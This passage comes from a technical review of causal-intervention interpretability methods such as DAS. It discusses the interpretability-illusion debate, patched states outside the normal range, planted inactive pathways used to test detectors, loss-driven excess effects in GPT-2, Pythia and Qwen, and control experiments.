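This uniqueness is of limited use. All the network's normal states lie along (1, 0, 1)/√2, so swapping along that direction copies the entire state. This is the same as whole-state patching, which does not show where in the layer the input is. The requirement also excludes the third neuron, because the state (1, 0, 5) never occurs normally, even though it differs from the normal state (5, 0, 5) only in the first neuron, which the output ignores.

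### The nullspace test

In a larger network, we can often calculate the disconnected directions from the weights, though we can't find them by looking at single neurons. The nullspace of a weight matrix is the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero. If everything that leaves a site passes through one matrix, the directions in that matrix's nullspace are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues mostly studied the hidden activations of feed-forward layers (MLPs), which have many disconnected dimensions. Each of these layers in GPT-2 small expands 768 numbers into 3,072 hidden activations, then uses an output matrix to compress them back to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions must therefore be disconnected from the layer's output.

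Their test of a direction v goes as follows:

1. Split v into v_null, its projection onto the nullspace of the output matrix, and the remainder v_row, which is perpendicular to the nullspace.
2. Swap along v and measure the effect.
3. Swap along v_row alone. If the effect stays about the same, the disconnected part was unnecessary.
4. As controls, swap along v_null alone, which should do nothing, and then swap the whole layer.
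5. Compare how far apart the inputs lie along v_null and along v_row. If they differ much more along v_null, then v_row is close to dormant.

A large drop in step 3 suggests that the swap picked up the difference between the inputs from the disconnected part and changed the output through the dormant part. Neither part could produce this effect alone, since v_null has no effect on the output and v_row hardly differs between the inputs.

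Gradient descent can favor a roughly equal mix of the disconnected and dormant directions. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, intervening along v changes the activation along the dormant direction by an amount proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

### A direction in layer 8 of GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues used the indirect object identification task, with one variable for the position of the repeated name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position into the residual stream, the running total of every component's output, and heads in layers 9 and 10 read it. Layer 8's feed-forward sublayer lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

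The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this feed-forward layer and one in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference on average, where 100 percent means that the two names had equal logits.

| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
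| Feed-forward layer, whole | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward layer, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

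The direction in the feed-forward layer loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the expected equal mixture. Swapping the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the original name, so the layer's normal output doesn't carry the position information that the single direction seemed to show.

The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect. It also has a larger effect than the whole state, as learned directions often do according to Tanyel and Ayvaz. The test is less exact here because every direction in the residual stream is readable by some later component. Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as connected if three of the heads that copy the name could read it. Together, these heads read 192 of the 768 dimensions. A random direction would have about half its length in those dimensions,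 while the DAS direction had 91 percent.

Two other results support the residual direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly moves those heads' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Also, among the components that write to the residual stream, only the heads already known to supply the position signal wrote different values along this direction for the two name orders.

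The problem remained when the researchers used more dimensions. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the feed-forward layer reduced the logit difference by 62 percent, but by only 17 percent after they separated the connected and disconnected parts of its basis vectors. This separation prevented the swap from transferring a signal from one part to the other.

In the most persuasive experiment, Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, trained a direction in this random layer, and added the change it caused to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. DAS therefore didn't need anything the real layer had learned to find a direction with this effect.

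They argue that similar directions probably exist in any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The layer receives the signal as input, and its hidden activations usually still separate the two cases, including along directions that the output matrix discards. The output matrix can also produce almost any change in the residual stream, so some hidden direction will have the desired effect. Adding that direction to a discarded one that separates the cases gives a direction like (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the small network.

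This may also explain why ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix to make a model assert something false, often works in layers that don't appear to store the fact being edited. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction in the hidden activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, almost none of the effect remained.

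### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling these directions illusions. They first applied the nullspace test to the third neuron of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues had presented as the faithful one.

The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping along this part gives an output of 1.8. Only 20 percent of the effect remains, so the test wrongly rejects (0, 0, 1).

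This figure depends on leaving the connected part at its length of 0.45, while swapping a subspace normally uses a vector of length one. Rescaling it gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, which is in the table of solutions above, so the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale and say this makes the result even worse for the third neuron, but the direct calculation shows the opposite.

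Rescaling doesn't fix the test in this network. The output depends on only one direction, so every solution on the curve has the same connected part after rescaling, and they all pass the test. Without rescaling, 40 percent of the effect survives for (1, 1, 0)/√2 and 10 percent for (1, 0, 1)/√2. The direction that relies on the dormant neuron then keeps more of its effect than either the third neuron or the only direction that leaves the network in a normal state. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the faithful direction here.

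They also explain why a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part. Activations vary along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and those directions need not be perpendicular to the ones that later layers ignore. So a disconnected part is not by itself evidence of a problem.

Their third point is that the small network carries its input in two equally good ways. Take (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 as new axes in place of the first two neurons. The output is then

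x − x + x

We can say that the third term carries the input and the first two cancel, or that the first term carries it and the other two cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit in a footnote that their labels are artificial in this example, since another rotation makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 the carrier and makes one of the remaining axes disconnected and the other dormant. The curve of solutions also supports the view that the labels are artificial. We have no reason to prefer the third neuron unless we give the original neurons a special status.

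These objections weaken the small example much more than the GPT-2 result. The output matrix in GPT-2 reads 768 dimensions, so different directions have different connected parts even after rescaling, and the test can distinguish them. More importantly, swapping the whole hidden layer of the small network changes the output completely, while swapping the whole feed-forward layer in GPT-2 has almost no useful effect.

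The simpler explanation is that the feed-forward layer plays no part in transmitting the position. The swaps don't rule out that it contains two position signals that always cancel, because adding and subtracting a disconnected and a dormant direction always gives two directions with opposite effects. But then the layer with random weights would also contain such signals, as presumably would many other layers between communicating components. This argument assumes that the feed-forward layer is a meaningful unit, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, but that is more reasonable than giving special status to one neuron among three.

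### How much the GPT-2 result proves

Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in the feed-forward layer had an IIA of only 4.2 percent, although the model gets the task right more than 90 percent of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything. In their own replication, DAS reached an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the feed-forward layer, so the two groups agree on the measurements.

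They argue that the logit difference can exaggerate small effects. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.505 and an intervention lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. The logit difference does exaggerate effects in near ties, but GPT-2 starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Reducing an average logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7 percent is a substantial change, since it lowers those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1.

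A low IIA doesn't show that a component is irrelevant either. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0 percent, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the position signal. The answer changed only when several heads changed together, which is why Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit difference.

Still, researchers following the usual practice would have rejected an alignment with an IIA of 4.2 percent. The experiment shows that DAS can produce a sizeable effect through a normally inactive pathway, but it does not show that alignments with a high IIA do so.

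Makelov and colleagues had high success rates at changing GPT2-XL's answers about facts, for example from Paris to Rome for the location of the Eiffel Tower. But they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As Wu and colleagues object, such a direction only has to return the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for any other fact. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about alignments trained on many examples and tested on new ones.

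### States outside the normal range

Later work looked beyond disconnected and dormant directions and examined whether it matters if a patched state is one the network would never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that such states are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes never have this problem. The researchers also found patched states outside the normal range in practice, including in the boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca.

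Some of these states are harmless. The unusual part may lie in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Or a later layer may depend only on the sign of a variable, so an unusual combination of sizes makes no difference.

In the harmful cases, the unusual state activates a pathway that is normally inactive. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a hidden unit computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and outputs 0 whenever the result is negative. The network's normal states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs 0 for all four.

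A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the average difference between the classes, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the first B state to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and raises the unit's value to 0.5. The network now outputs A, but only because of a unit that is never active for a real A.

Such a change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the patched state gives the expected answer until a context signal exceeds 0.75, then switches to a third class. Normal states switch to that class only when the signal is at least 1.

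Whether a departure is harmful depends on what we claim. In the network with three neurons, the swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 produces (3, 2, 1) instead of the normal state (5, 0, 5). The output weights map the difference, (−2, 2, −4), to 0, so both states give the same output. The departure therefore doesn't affect the claim that the swap controls the output, but it undermines claims about which neurons normally carry the input.

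To keep patched states closer to normal ones, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they use the algorithm to work out what values the variables should have afterwards, average some normal activations that have those values, and penalise the patched state's distance from this average. With a small weight on the penalty, the Alpaca alignment produced patched states closer to normal ones without losing accuracy.

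They also tried a version of the penalty restricted to the directions that DAS had assigned to variables, on an artificial classification task. Training on this penalty alone reduced the distance between the patched and normal distributions from 0.032 to 0.007. The IIA was 0.997 with the ordinary loss and 0.9988 with the penalty. Training on the penalty also produced alignments that worked better on classes outside the training set.

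The penalty discourages harmless departures as much as harmful ones, and the researchers stress that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is small. The proposed algorithm also determines which normal activations the penalty uses as targets, so the penalty would pull the patched states towards different targets under two rival algorithms.

### Planting inactive pathways on purpose

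Testing how well such safeguards work requires a model whose inactive pathways are known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added inactive pathways to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. They set each added unit's threshold just above the highest value the unit reached on any test prompt, so it stayed inactive on all of them and the models' answers did not change. They could then switch the pathways off after an intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

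They then trained DAS to change the pronoun that a model predicts after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". When the planted pathways were easy to detect, 87 to 91 percent of the swaps in GPT-2 gave the intended pronoun. But in 90 to 95 percent of these successes, the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. The high success rate here therefore came from pathways that are normally inactive, which the earlier GPT-2 experiment had not shown.

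The result depended on the task. When GPT-2 had to choose between "is" and "are", the planted pathways dominated at most 7 percent of DAS's successes. Liu and Chen suggest that the model's own signal is stronger for this task. The planted pathways dominated more often in the larger models, in 17 to 76 percent of successes for the types that were easy to detect.

Checking whether the patched state looks normal didn't expose these false successes. Liu and Chen scored the check by the probability that it ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest normal state scored between 0.21 and 0.46. False successes were usually closer to normal states than genuine ones were, perhaps because a small change is enough to activate a planted pathway.

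Examining activity later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the normal range of each later feed-forward neuron on prompts with the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while holding each of these neurons within its range, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed single neurons outside their ranges.

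They also planted pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range, so that only the combination of values was unusual. The score on these pathways was between 0.39 and 0.70 for the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with similar normal ones raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it remained at chance for pronouns in Qwen.

Penalising abnormal activity in later layers during training also helped. In GPT-2, it reduced the share of successful pronoun swaps that relied on easily detected pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty wasn't enough when the researchers prevented DAS from using the model's genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92 percent of its remaining successes still came from the planted pathways.

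In the unmodified models, ordinary DAS almost never depended on neurons outside their normal range. The highest rate was 0.8 percent of successes, for pronouns in GPT-2. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the problem may be uncommon in practice, at least for these tasks. But when Liu and Chen excluded the main directions of variation from the search in Qwen, about 30 percent of the successful swaps between "is" and "are" relied on abnormal activity. Without a known mechanism, they couldn't confirm that these suspicious cases were false.

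The low rates don't rule out subtler pathways. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to the models with planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94 percent of the false successes that involved neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6 percent of those with only unusual combinations. The criterion also covered only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that ran through the attention heads.

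## Separating the network's effect from the effect of the training objective

An intervention's effect can also be suspiciously large. In GPT-2's residual stream, Makelov and colleagues reduced the logit difference more by copying a single DAS direction than by copying the whole state. The whole state includes that direction, so we might expect copying all of it to do at least as much. Such results are common in published work. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that most of the extra effect comes from the loss used to train the direction, although researchers often take it as a sign that the direction isolates the variable more cleanly.

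### The total effect of changing the input

One of their examples is a film review, "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source prompt has "vile" in place of "sweet" and "hated" in place of "cherished", so the next word should change from "great" to "terrible". Let z be the model's raw score for the source's answer minus its raw score for the base's answer. The total effect is the change in z when we replace the entire input:

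T = z(source) − z(base)

Suppose "great" is ahead by 3 points after the positive review and "terrible" is ahead by 2 after the negative one. Then z goes from −3 to 2, and T is 5. An intervention that raises z by 2.5 has an effect of 0.5T. One that raises it by 10 has an effect of 2T and makes the model more confident in "terrible" than the negative review does.

### Complete and partial cuts

Whole-state patching changes z by exactly the total effect, T, if the output depends on the input only through the activations we copy. This is true of two kinds of site, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call complete cuts. One is every token position in a layer, if the two prompts have the same length and their positions match. The other is the readout, the last layer's output at the last token. Copying all the activations at such a site from the source run gives the rest of the network the same activations as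 in that run, so it produces the same output.

Most DAS experiments intervene on a partial cut, such as one token position in a middle layer. Later layers can still read the other positions, which keep their base values. In the film review, copying only the adjective's state or only the verb's state at layer 2 has about half the total effect.

The effect of whole-state patching at a partial cut, G, has to be measured, and it can exceed T. In Pythia-410m, copying the complete states at both the adjective and the verb in layer 15 had an effect of 1.217T. The effect of a learned direction at a partial cut should therefore be compared with G at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz call the amount by which a learned effect exceeds G the excess.

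### How a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives the rate at which z changes along each axis. To first order, meaning that we treat z as changing in proportion to the size of a step, adding a vector v to the base state changes z by w·v. Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Swapping along a direction d of length one adds only the component of Δ along d, so its effect is

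e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Averaged over many pairs of inputs, this becomes

e(d) = dᵀMd

where M is the average of (wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ)/2.

The components of Δ along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

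Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The inputs differ only along the first axis, but z increases along both axes.

| What we copy | Change in the state | Change in z |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Direction (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

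The direction (0.924, 0.383) lies halfway between Δ and w. Copying along it loses a little of the change along the first axis but adds 0.354 along the second, where the base and source are identical. Copying along the perpendicular direction moves the state back by 0.354 along the second axis. Copying the whole state combines both changes, so the movements along the second axis cancel and the effect is 1.

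The direction (1, 0) represents the variable better than this one, even though its effect is 1 rather than 1.207. If w were (0, 1), copying the whole state would have no effect, but the direction halfway between Δ and w would still have an effect of 0.5, because it would combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

When w points the same way for every pair of inputs, the largest effect of any direction, relative to that of the whole state, is

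½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state. This gives 1.207 at 45 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. The less of the change that lies along w, the more a single direction can exceed the whole.

### What each objective selects

The effect of a single direction can be any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, which are −0.207 and 1.207 in the example. The network and the chosen inputs fix this range, and the training objective determines where in the range the learned direction's effect falls.

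An objective that always rewards a larger effect selects the top eigenvector of M, the direction with the largest effect. If the objective instead sets a target effect, every direction with that effect satisfies it. If the target in the example is 1, both (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 satisfy the objective, even though the inputs differ along only one of them.

A real network has many more such directions. States in Qwen2.5-0.5B have 896 dimensions, so the unit-length directions form an 895-dimensional surface, and requiring a particular average effect normally leaves an 894-dimensional one. A better target can remove the excess without making the alignment any closer to unique.

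An objective that rewards a larger effect usually gives a unique direction, apart from its sign. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS with cross-entropy at the readout for ten passes through the data, the directions from three random starts had a median cosine similarity of 0.995. But this direction depends on w as well as on how the inputs change the state. Separate runs may therefore agree only because the loss has a single optimum, even if the network does not store the variable along that direction.

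The losses that researchers use are slightly more complicated. Cross-entropy rewards a higher probability for the source's answer, but the reward shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Lowering the score of a base answer that is already improbable also reduces the loss very little. With a squared error computed separately for each pair of inputs, a direction must have the right effect on every pair, which rules out some directions with the right average effect.

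Even so, directions trained with the squared error had a median cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the theoretical first-order optimum for that loss, although most had nearly the intended effect. Incomplete training may explain some of this difference.

Restricting the directions DAS can search can also reduce the excess. Suppose every pair of inputs changes the state along the same direction, and DAS can combine this direction with only seven random ones in a 2,048-dimensional space. At an angle of 80 degrees, the largest possible effect is then about 1.03 times that of patching the whole state, compared with 3.38 times without the restriction. If DAS can use only the direction of the change, its swaps are the same as whole-state patching.

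### Changing only the loss

To test the theory, Tanyel and Ayvaz used 90 tasks from six published sources, including subject-verb agreement, film reviews, facts about cities, and indirect object identification. They tested fourteen models from six families, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. For each model and task, they trained a single direction at the readout with each of four losses, using the same three random starts. This gave 1,168 combinations of model and task that met their criteria. Because the readout is a complete cut, they could compare every effect with T. The table shows three of the four losses.

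| Loss | What minimises it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Certainty in the source's answer | Median effect of 1.64T to 3.00T, depending on the model |
| Squared error | An effect of T on each pair | Median distance of 3.0% from T |
| Distribution matching | The source run's probabilities for all tokens | Median effect of 0.91T to 1.06T, depending on the model |

The fourth loss rewarded the average effect directly, as the theory assumes. In 1,124 of the combinations, the researchers found a direction whose effect was reliably above T. Directions trained with the fourth loss exceeded T in all of these, and those trained with cross-entropy did in 1,096. Since the model, data and starting directions were the same for every loss, this is strong evidence that the loss causes most of the excess.

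The exceptions also fit the explanation. In 27 of the 28 combinations where cross-entropy did not exceed T, the base answer was "ever", to which the models typically gave a probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. Much of the largest possible effect came from lowering the score of "ever" further, which hardly reduces cross-entropy.

The theory also predicted how large the excess could be. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between w and the average change was 79.7 degrees. The largest effect calculated from this angle was typically within 2 to 6 percent of the largest effect the researchers could find. They left Gemma-2-9B out of this comparison because it compresses its final scores.

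A direction might have a larger effect than the whole state for a legitimate reason. In the original agreement tasks, the base might contain "minister" and the source "senators", so the noun changes as well as its number. If the change of noun partly cancelled the effect of number, a direction that carried only number should have the larger effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore made new pairs in which only the number changed. On these pairs, the median effects of cross-entropy DAS ranged from 1.20T to 2.14T across models, compared with 1.17T to 2.09T on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the change of noun as an explanation for the results on the agreement tasks, though another feature of plural nouns could still contribute.

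Using more dimensions didn't remove the excess either. With twenty possible names in the indirect object task, a single direction had a median effect of only 0.15T to 0.23T, because one direction couldn't work for so many pairs of answers. With 16 dimensions, DAS had effects of 1.13T to 1.60T across every model tested. The excess also grew with model size within each of the three families compared.

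### Inside the network

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of whole-state patching separately at each site inside the network. A site was the last token of a word or phrase at one layer. They tested 18,221 sites in six models with up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of them, cross-entropy DAS had a reliably larger effect than whole-state patching, typically by 0.14T.

A site may affect the output only in combination with another part of the sentence, so copying its state alone could underestimate its importance. The researchers therefore also copied each site together with one other region of the same layer and subtracted the effect of that region alone. They used this difference whenever it was larger than the site's own effect on the training pairs, and called the result the effect in the best context. DAS still exceeded this effect at 15,998 sites.

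At 4,300 sites, DAS had a clear positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even in its best context. Most of the DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04T, although a tenth were above 0.43T. A researcher who looked only at DAS scores could conclude that the network used the variable at these sites.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Each token takes in information from earlier tokens according to its attention weights. Swapping a learned direction can increase the weight on the edited token, even if the real difference between the inputs leaves that weight unchanged, so later tokens take in more information from it.

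When the researchers repeated the interventions with all later attention weights held at their base values, the total excess fell by 58 percent, but the total effect of whole-state patching fell by only 10 percent.

The choice of target mattered here too. With a squared error aimed at T, the learned effect was typically 0.09T above that of whole-state patching, nearly as much as the 0.11T for cross-entropy. With a squared error aimed at the site's own G, the effects were close to G. This second result is weak evidence by itself, since training optimized for it, but it shows that directions with an effect close to G exist.

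Swapping a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, even when the direction is found without training. Outside the indirect object task, the direction given by the average difference between the two classes of input had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and the direction of the average gradient had 0.93 times that effect. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. The excess therefore depends on which direction we swap, and training with a loss that rewards large effects will tend to find such directions.

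### Published benchmark scores

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia models. It scored each method by how much its swaps changed the log odds of the two answers (the change in z), using the best region of the sentence in each layer and averaging over layers. DAS scored well above the other methods. However, the score has no upper limit, so a method can rank higher by producing a larger effect than the network's own.

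For example, the next word after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown" should be "any", but if the sentence starts with "The" instead of "No", it should be "some". On this task, in the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, DAS scored 5.16, while whole-state patching, which copies the entire state, scored 2.09. Across the benchmark, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the published DAS score was typically 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model, while the other methods did so in only 112 of 1,740 comparisons.

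Arora and colleagues had already suspected that DAS gained much of its advantage from training on the model's outputs, and used control tasks to adjust for this. Researchers can also check individual sites by comparing each score with the result of whole-state patching.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the released code, which swapped the token positions of the base and source. This affected the 19 tasks in which the two sentences could have different numbers of tokens. After they corrected it in five model sizes, the median score for the difference between class averages rose from 0.58–0.78 to 0.96–0.98 times that of whole-state patching. Linear probes improved to a similar level. DAS still scored much higher, at 1.9 to 3.7 times whole-state patching. The error had made the simpler methods look worse than they were, but it wasn't the reason for DAS's lead.

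DAS might also have scored higher because it found better regions to patch. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and measured whole-state patching at the regions where DAS did best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best regions, so almost all of the gap was DAS's excess over whole-state patching at the same regions.

The rebuilt maps supported one of the benchmark's main findings about location, that in Pythia-1b information about the word "No" moves first to "that", then to the auxiliary verb, and finally to the main verb. But at layers 6 to 8, DAS still had an effect of 1.1T to 1.4T at "No", while whole-state patching had an effect of at most 0.06T. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97 percent of the DAS effect. Someone who relied on DAS alone would probably conclude that "No" was still an important site at those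 layers.

Some published effects above 100 percent are unreliable. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues reported that swapping a sentiment direction at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b produced 109.8 percent of the total effect. Patching the whole state at those positions produces exactly 100 percent. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7 percent, but with a confidence interval from 85.0 to 137.4 percent. There were fewer than 30 test prompts per model, so the original figure may have been above 100 percent by chance.

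Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide an excess effect, because making the model more confident doesn't increase IIA once the patched output favours the intended answer. At the readout, median IIA ranged across models from 0.96 to 1.00 for cross-entropy DAS, 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state patching, and 0.86 to 0.94 for squared error. Someone choosing a loss by IIA would therefore pick cross-entropy, even though squared error came much closer to the total effect. The same excess may explain why Sutter and colleagues sometimes found that a linear map's IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy.

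### Matching the source run's distribution

Distribution matching trains the intervention to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives after reading the source prompt. CDAS, a version of DAS that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses this kind of loss. If the model gives "terrible" a probability of 0.7 after the negative review, cross-entropy continues to fall as the intervention raises this to 0.99. CDAS minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero only when they are identical, so going from 0.7 to 0.99 would increase its loss.

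In the readout experiments, the effect of CDAS was close to T on average but ranged from −0.15T to 1.95T across combinations of model and task. The loss compares probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and a single direction may be unable to match them all. The direction that matches best overall may then have the wrong effect on the two answers of interest.

CDAS also has the wrong target at a partial cut, because the source run's output reflects every word that changed, while one site may pass on only a small part of that change. At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no clear positive effect even in its best context. CDAS still produced an effect that met the study's criteria at 3,720 of these sites, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. The CDAS effects were smaller, with a median of 0.02T.

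*Programmable Semantic Interventions* also takes its targets from the model, but only for a list of candidate answers. In a multiple-choice source question, the model might give label C a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels 0.05 each. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.82 and about 0.06 each. The loss trains the subspace to reproduce these rescaled probabilities over the matching choices in the base question, even when their labels are different letters.

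One version of the loss also rewards moving probability from all other tokens to the candidates, so it can still push the output further than the source run would. Other versions leave out this reward or keep the candidates' total probability at its value in the base run.

On science questions, a subspace trained in this way followed the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than one trained on the correct answers. This makes sense because a subspace trained on correct answers has to make the model answer correctly even when it normally wouldn't.

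*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses distribution matching to train a small module that edits the activations. Because the module has its own weights, it can compute a new edit, whereas DAS can only copy part of a source state. A close match is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with DAS that the network already had a suitable variable at that location.

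### Checking a learned effect in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching:

1. Copy the whole state at the site where the direction was trained, using the best context, and record the effect and a confidence interval. At a complete cut, this effect is T.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the whole interval for this ratio is above 1, attribute the excess to the trained direction and do not count it as further evidence about the site.
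3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned intervention with attention held fixed, to find out how much of its effect depends on changed attention weights.

In the film review, DAS had an effect of 0.86T at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, while whole-state patching had an effect of only 0.102T, with an interval from 0.093T to 0.110T. The DAS effect was 8.5 times as large, with an interval from 7.8 to 9.3, and the excess was about 0.76T. The network evidently passes only about a tenth of the total effect through this site, although the DAS result alone would normally look like strong evidence that the verb carries the sentiment there. With attention held fixed, the DAS effect fell to 0.09T, so the learned direction acts mostly by changing attention.

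By contrast, DAS and whole-state patching had almost the same effect at the adjective in layer 8 (0.53T and 0.54T). A ratio below 1 is not evidence against a direction, because the best context may include a second region that the learned intervention does not change.

### Whether whole-state patching is the right reference

Whole-state patching is a suitable reference if the base and source differ only in the variable of interest and the correct answer after the swap is the source's answer. Tests that separate two algorithms often use pairs that don't meet these conditions. For example, in the best test of a AND b for the expression (a AND b) OR c, both inputs give True. Copying only a AND b should change the answer to False, but copying the whole state gives True again. The correct subspace must therefore have a larger effect than the whole state. The three-step check would wrongly count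 the subspace's effect as excess.

Similarly, some benchmark pairs require one fact about a city to change while the others stay the same. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that whole-state patching should fail on these pairs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* calls whole-state patching a crude baseline because one state carries many variables. A researcher can avoid the problem by measuring effect size on pairs that differ only in the variable of interest and using other pairs to test which variable the subspace carries.

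Copying the whole state also measures only a net effect. If a site contains two signals that cancel, a learned direction might isolate one of them and produce a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the rest of the network receives only the net result, which is a good reason not to attribute the larger effect to the site on these inputs. The separate signals may still exist, however, and Wu and colleagues could regard them as hidden causal structure, as they did in their dispute with Makelov and colleagues.

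A ratio of 1 doesn't establish that a direction is the right one. In the network with three hidden neurons, the disputed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass the check. A direction with a ratio above 1 may still be partly right. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole state, but Makelov and colleagues had independent evidence that the model used it.

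*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses a penalty to keep patched states close to normal ones, but a patched state can be close to normal ones and still have too large an effect. A swap along one direction never moves the state further than patching the whole state does, so you can't tell from the size of the movement whether the effect is too large.

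First-order theory is less reliable inside the network than at the readout, where its estimate of the whole-state effect was typically within 4 percent of T. At 4,894 sites inside the network, at least one run of cross-entropy DAS exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The three-step check compares measured effects, so it doesn't depend on this theory.

However, the best context includes at most one other region, and the researchers copied only the last token of each region. If the network uses three regions together, the reference will be too low and the excess will look too large. Inside the network, they tested only single directions, mostly in models with up to a billion parameters. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results, but on only three grammatical tasks.

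## Running controls: untrained networks, false labels, new seeds and new inputs

Comparing a learned direction with whole-state patching shows whether the direction's effect is too large for its site, but not how easily the search could have found such an effect in a network without the mechanism. To estimate that, we can repeat the search under conditions where it should fail. We can also change the seed, the data and the kind of input, since a real alignment should survive those changes.

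### Repeating the search on an untrained network

Researchers can test an alignment by running the complete search on a network with the same architecture but random weights, keeping the algorithm, site, number of dimensions, training pairs and number of restarts the same. If the published score is the best of three runs, the control score must also be the best of three. They then compare the two networks' IIA on new pairs. If the untrained network scores nearly as well, this counts against the alignment, because the search evidently did not depend on anything the trained network had learned.

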